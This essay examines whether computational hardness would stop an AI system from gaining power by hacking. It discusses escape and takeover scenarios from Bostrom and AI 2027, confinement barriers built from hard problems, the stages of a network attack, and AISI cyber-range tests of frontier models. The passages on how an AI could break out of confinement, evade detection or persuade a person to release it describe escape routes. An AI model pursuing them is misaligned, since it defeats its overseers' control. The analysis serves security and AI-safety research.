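Whether cheap discovery of vulnerabilities helps or harms users depends mainly on how quickly patches reach their machines. A browser company can pay for the search, review the patches and update most users automatically, so cheap discovery probably helps its users. The owner of an old router may never install an update, and attackers learn more about how to break into it from each published fix. Cheap discovery probably makes such owners less safe, even though the latest version of the software becomes safer.

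Shorter disclosure deadlines would put more pressure on slow organisations. Google's Project Zero finds flaws in other companies' software and usually gives them 90 days before publishing. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Vendors that can meet the deadline will protect their users sooner, but the rest will leave users exposed to a published flaw without a patch.

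## Does gaining power through hacking require solving any intractable problem?

If AI makes it easy to find flaws in machines that nobody patches, an AI system might use hacking to gain power for itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists hacking as one of six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. An AI with this superpower could take over computers across the internet, escape from the machine meant to confine it, steal money, or seize infrastructure and military robots. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a more modest hacking ability. In the scenario, a fictional company's safety team concludes that the company's model, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection.

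Both scenarios involve finding flaws, getting past locks and planning many steps ahead, all of which are intractable or undecidable in the worst case. Some writers therefore expect computational hardness to stop such an AI, or at least keep it from getting far ahead of people.

### Walls made of hard problems

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, states this objection most directly. Adams argues that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about it, but computer scientists have defined hardness that precisely, and their definition applies to every possible solver. If no quick algorithm for satisfiability exists, a superintelligence doesn't have one either. Adams suggests building barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages. He adds that hard problems are so common in ordinary tasks that an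 AI would keep running into them even without such barriers.

The strongest version of the proposal might rely on digital signatures. Suppose a data centre runs only programs its owner has signed, and a bank moves money only on signed instructions. An AI would then have to forge a signature to run its own code there or take money. If the best way to do that is to guess a 128-bit key, a machine making a billion billion guesses a second would need about 10 trillion years to try every key, and one a million times faster would still need about 10 million years.

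Adams's own examples are weaker than this. They include finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, satisfiability, and packing a bag with the most valuable items. All three are NP-complete, so they are hard in the worst case. But a barrier has to be hard in practically every case. Factoring isn't known to be NP-hard, so even a proof that NP-complete problems have no quick algorithms wouldn't show that RSA is secure. Adams acknowledges that he has no complete recipe for turning cryptography into AI safety.

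Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that AI won't improve itself explosively because most interesting real problems get much harder as they get bigger. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet they still can't do exact calculations for systems with more than a few electrons.

Suppose designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor √2 ≈ 1.41 times as intelligent as itself. The next gain would be a factor of √1.41 ≈ 1.19, and the one after that 1.09. Even if this continued forever, the gains would only double the first AI's intelligence. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes a similar argument using chess, where more computing power brings diminishing returns. Its author finds it very plausible that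 designing machines works the same way, but says we can't know for sure.

These two arguments are about how fast AI can improve, not about hacking. Even if both are right, AI models have already found hundreds of flaws in Linux and Firefox without an intelligence explosion.

### Going round the wall

According to the complexity argument, as Gwern describes it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are hard, and agents can solve hard tasks only when they are small. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than its rivals, so it earns only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. The argument needs all of these premises, and Gwern considers each of them questionable or false.

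The premise that most tasks are hard relies on results about methods that give an exact answer in every case. An agent can often accept an approximate answer, use a method that works on typical cases, or replace the problem with an easier one. Intruders routinely do the last of these. Gwern cites examples from the documents about the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden leaked. Without needing a faster way to factor large numbers, the agency intercepted computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapped private cables between data centres, and got keys by legal order or break-in.

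Gwern also rejects the premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems, because better programs and more hardware can multiply an agent's speed by thousands or millions. How much this helps depends on the problem. A fuzzer that runs a million times faster can get past a four-byte comparison in about four seconds instead of 50 days. But the same speedup lets someone guessing a key search only about 20 more bits, so a 128-bit key is still out of reach.

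The premise that a small advantage brings only a small reward fits security badly. An intruder who finds a flaw the day before everyone installs the patch may gain control of the whole network, but would gain nothing by finding it a day later. Small advantages can also add up over a series of contests. In Gwern's example, a chess program expected to win 94% of its games against the strongest human would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

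Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but Gwern points out that an AI could acquire more. If doubling intelligence takes four times the work, 1,000 times as much computing power would be enough for an AI about 32 times as intelligent. In Bostrom's scenario, hacking is one way to get the extra computing power.

Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who notes that if NP-complete problems have no quick algorithms, that limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as to computers. To defeat humanity, Aaronson writes, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution, not quick solutions to every such problem. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works. In the board game Go, for example, finding perfect moves on ever larger boards is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, but programs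 beat the best human players without playing perfectly.

As in Go, an AI can win without solving a hard problem when its opponent can't solve it either. But breaking a cipher doesn't involve an opponent who makes mistakes, so better heuristics may not help. The replies from Gwern and Aaronson refute the claim that hardness will hold back any AI whatever people do, but not Adams's proposal to deliberately build barriers from problems that are hard in nearly every case. Whether such barriers work depends on whether an attacker has to go through them.

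### The stages of an attack

Someone who wants to gain power by hacking has to find a flaw, gain access to a machine, extend that access to the rest of the network, keep it, and turn it into something useful. Each stage involves a problem that is hard in the worst case.

| Stage | Problem | Worst case | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Does any input make this program break a rule? | Undecidable; NP-complete with limits on input length and running time | One input to one program |
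| Gaining access | Which secret will this lock accept? | Exponential in the length of the key, if guessing is the best method | One weak lock, or a way round it |
| Widening access | Does any series of steps lead to the target? | PSPACE-complete | One series, which needn't be the shortest |
| Keeping access | Is this program malicious? (the defender's problem) | Undecidable | One program that this defender overlooks |
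| Using access | Which choice of targets is worth most? | NP-hard | A choice that is good enough |

At the first stage, the attacker can choose which program to attack as well as what input to give it. An attacker who finds no vulnerability in a mail server after a week can try the printer instead.

Having a choice of targets also helps an attacker guess passwords. Suppose a company has 500 employees, and each has a 1% chance of using a password from a list of common ones. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. An attacker who can start from any account will probably find one with a common password, while an attacker who needs the chief engineer's account has a 1% chance. Limits on login attempts and a second login step, such as a code from a phone, make both attacks harder. The attacker may not need to guess at all if the login program has a flaw or an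 employee falls for a fake email.

Gaining more access to a network is a planning problem. For example, a laptop might be able to open a shared folder containing a password for the backup server, which holds the payroll. If an intruder never loses access once gained, anyone who knows these connections can easily find a route by starting with the laptop, adding everything it opens, then everything those things open, and so on. Each round either adds something new or ends the search, so a network with 10,000 machines and accounts needs at most 10,000 rounds.

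Planning becomes PSPACE-complete when one step can destroy the chance to take another, for example by locking an account or restarting a server. The planner may then have to consider the order of steps and an enormous number of combinations. Typical cases can still be manageable. Gwern cites a planner that handled a competition problem with 989,250 possible actions by turning it into a satisfiability formula with almost 20 million variables, which the solver solved without ever having to undo a guess. A real intruder doesn't have a complete map of the network, and has to explore it and revise the plan.

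At the fourth stage, undecidability is a problem for the defender. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen used an argument like Turing's to prove that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus. But defenders don't have to classify every program. They can refuse to run any program that isn't on an approved list, or look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that copies the whole payroll at night. The attacker then has to stay within what this defender considers normal behaviour.

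The last stage can include problems like Adams's bag. Suppose an intruder has time to copy 100 gigabytes of files and wants the most valuable selection. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but a simple method approximates it. The intruder takes the files with the highest value per gigabyte until the next one doesn't fit, then compares the result with the single most valuable file that fits. The better of the two is always worth at least half as much as the best selection. Approximations are often far closer. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

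Turning stolen money or secrets into lasting influence requires predicting how people will react, which isn't a precise enough problem to have a complexity class. One commenter on the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the world is chaotic and that uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a plan. This is a good reason to doubt an elaborate plan fixed in advance, but it applies less to an attacker who watches what happens and adjusts.

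Computational hardness can even help the attacker at this stage. Criminals who use *ransomware* encrypt a company's files and demand money for the key. If they use a sound cipher correctly, the company can't decrypt the files without the key, however much computing power it buys.

### Where hardness stops an attacker

Some goals do require solving an intractable problem, unless the attacker can find a way round it.

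An attacker who has recorded strongly encrypted traffic can't read it without the key, but can try to steal the message from the sender's or recipient's computer. If both computers have deleted the message and the key, the attacker would have to break the cipher.

**Forging signatures.** A phone that accepts only signed updates will reject an attacker's unsigned version. Without forging a signature, the attacker can try to steal the signing key or get its owner to sign something harmful. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had slipped code into SolarWinds's network software before the company signed it. Thousands of customers installed the validly signed update.

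*10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some cryptographic algorithms will withstand even a superintelligence, but questions whether it would matter that an AI couldn't crack the keys to your bitcoin wallet if it could take you and your computer apart atom by atom. This reply assumes that the AI already has more power than the wallet would give it. A simpler way to get the key is to copy it from the owner's computer. But if every copy of a strong key has been lost, neither the owner nor anyone else can spend the money.

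If a valid proof shows that a small kernel has no buffer overflow, and the proof's assumptions hold, no attacker can find one, however intelligent. This is a stronger barrier than computational hardness because there is no overflow to find. The attacker can still target anything the proof doesn't cover.

In all four cases, the workarounds exist mostly because someone has to use the system. An attacker who controls that person's computer can often read the message, sign the update or spend the money just as its owner can. A defender can remove some of these workarounds, for example by keeping a signing key in a separate device that shows its owner exactly what they are about to sign. If none are left, Adams is right and the attacker fails, however intelligent they are.

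The outcome depends on whether the attacker needs that particular system. A thief who wants money can try another bank, but an AI confined to one machine has to break out of that machine. Adams's idea is therefore most promising for confinement, where a defender can select the hardware, verify a small amount of software and permit only a few kinds of message. Even then, the AI is useful only if its answers reach people, and it might persuade one of them to let it out.

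Gaining power through hacking doesn't generally require solving an intractable problem. An attacker who can choose among ordinary networks needs one flaw and one attack route, and may find both with methods that fail on most hard cases. Intractability becomes a barrier when the attacker needs one particular thing and the defender has left no way to get it without solving an intractable problem.

### Attacks on simulated networks

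The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out several stages of an attack in a row, using *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. An attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

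In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

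Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a range based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version had never finished it.

A small improvement at each step can make a large difference to the whole attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate on each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. (Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.)

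AISI stresses that these ranges are easier than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders, and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The builders also included a route for the attacker to find.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, removes some of these advantages. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody planted a route to the target. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five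 months building the range, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold for much longer.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The models tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools. Their goal was to obtain the stored hash of an administrator's password, so they didn't have to recover the password from the hash.

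Zero Energy was still easier than AISI intended, because a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge, although the models had no passwords. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or security team.

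Some of these differences could make a real network easier to attack, because real companies have employees who click on bad links and servers they have forgotten about. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

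### Limits that aren't computational

Even if computational hardness doesn't prevent an AI from gaining power by hacking, that doesn't make a takeover likely, because an attacker can fail for many other reasons.

One obstacle is detection. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team, an intruder would get through all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, the figure would be 3%. An alert helps only if someone acts on it in time, but 15 hours gives a team that works around the clock a reasonable chance to cut off the affected machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's view that a real attacker would also have to get into the network first and avoid or outpace any defenders.

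A caught intruder can try elsewhere, though. At a 19% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 88%. This again favours an attacker who will accept any target, unless all the defenders fix the same weakness in response to the first alarm.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests using AI to strengthen systems, investigate alerts and automate parts of the response. In a two-week trial on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI used AI models to find and fix several real problems, including a setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to areas where people still contribute, such as niche skills, operations against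 physical equipment and insiders.

But even with equal access to models, organisations won't be equally protected, since many won't use them or will take months to act on the results. Commercial models have safeguards against misuse, which AISI switched off for its tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may soon have similar abilities without such safeguards. Haigh expects this during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones.

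Disconnecting a machine from the internet removes the easiest way in, and the NCSC advises organisations to take systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. Malicious software has still reached isolated networks on USB drives, as Gwern notes. But such an attack depends on someone carrying the drive in, and the attacker may have no way to receive stolen data or send new instructions.

Hacking a computer also doesn't give the intruder control of the building it stands in. An AI that copies itself to stolen servers needs powerful hardware and steady electricity, and the owner may notice the load or the bill and shut the servers down. Banks can freeze accounts and sometimes reverse transfers, and a factory's staff can often run equipment by hand or turn it off. These responses depend on people noticing what has happened, agreeing on what to do and having backups that the intruder hasn't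 reached.
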